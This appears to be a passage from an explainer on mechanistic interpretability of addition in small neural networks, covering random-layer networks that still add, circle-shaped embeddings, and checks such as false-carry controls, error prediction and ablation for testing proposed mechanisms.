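The wide random networks do add. Training finds an encoding of the digits from which the random layers produce the right result. Zhong and Andreas found that the computation uses only a small part of the space of possible vectors, which may be why a width of 16 isn't enough. For ten-digit addition, training the input embeddings alone was sufficient, while training only the unembedding gave 27.3 per cent accuracy.

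These networks also resemble trained ones internally. For addition mod 199, the embeddings form circles. The random network scored 0.88 on the measure that was 0.17 for the best-known Pizza network and 0.85 for its Clock counterpart, and Zhong and Andreas call its solution "Clock-like". Their other measure compares how the output responds to changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was also 0.88, which seems to fit that label less well, because the Pizza method is the one that begins by averaging the inputs.

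These networks can add, so a method that finds a carry in one of them may well be right. They are a better control for claims about training. Their embeddings contain circles even though training left the heads and MLPs unchanged, so circles in the embeddings don't show that training shaped the heads and MLPs to add. Testing whether a method finds things that aren't there requires a network that can't add, such as one whose embeddings are also random.

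The experiment may also help explain why flexible maps succeed so easily. Zhong and Andreas kept random layers fixed and trained an encoding around them until the layers could add. Training a map to make swaps work is similar. The map may find a computation that the later layers could do with the right input, even though the model never gives them that input when it adds.

### Choosing between the survivors

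Researchers can reduce the risk by deciding what kind of map to allow before they search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and leave researchers to choose case by case.

One practical check is to search for a mechanism that no accurate adder could use, such as a false carry that adds 1 to the tens whenever the units sum to at least 7. If a method finds the false carry about as easily as the real one, the map is too flexible. It would also make sense to train the map on some pairs of digits and test it on others, as with the unseen names.

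Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best ways to approach these questions. An account built to fit one set of problems becomes more credible if it correctly predicts what happens on a different kind of problem. Quirke and Barez did this when they predicted which carry cascades their one-layer network would get wrong.

Such predictions are most useful when they differ between rival accounts, as they do for 445 + 555 = 1000 and 454 + 545 = 999. A network that uses only three columns at a time should miss the carry in the first sum but get the second right. A network that compares a rough estimate with 1000 should sometimes fail on both, because both sums are so close to 1000. A network that resolves the whole cascade should get both right.

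If the network makes no mistakes, researchers can predict the effect of damaging it instead. Suppose an account identifies all the heads that deliver the carry to the hundreds digit. Removing them together should make that digit one too low whenever a carry is due, and leave the other digits unchanged. If the tens digit changes, or the hundreds digit is still right when a carry is due, the account needs revision.
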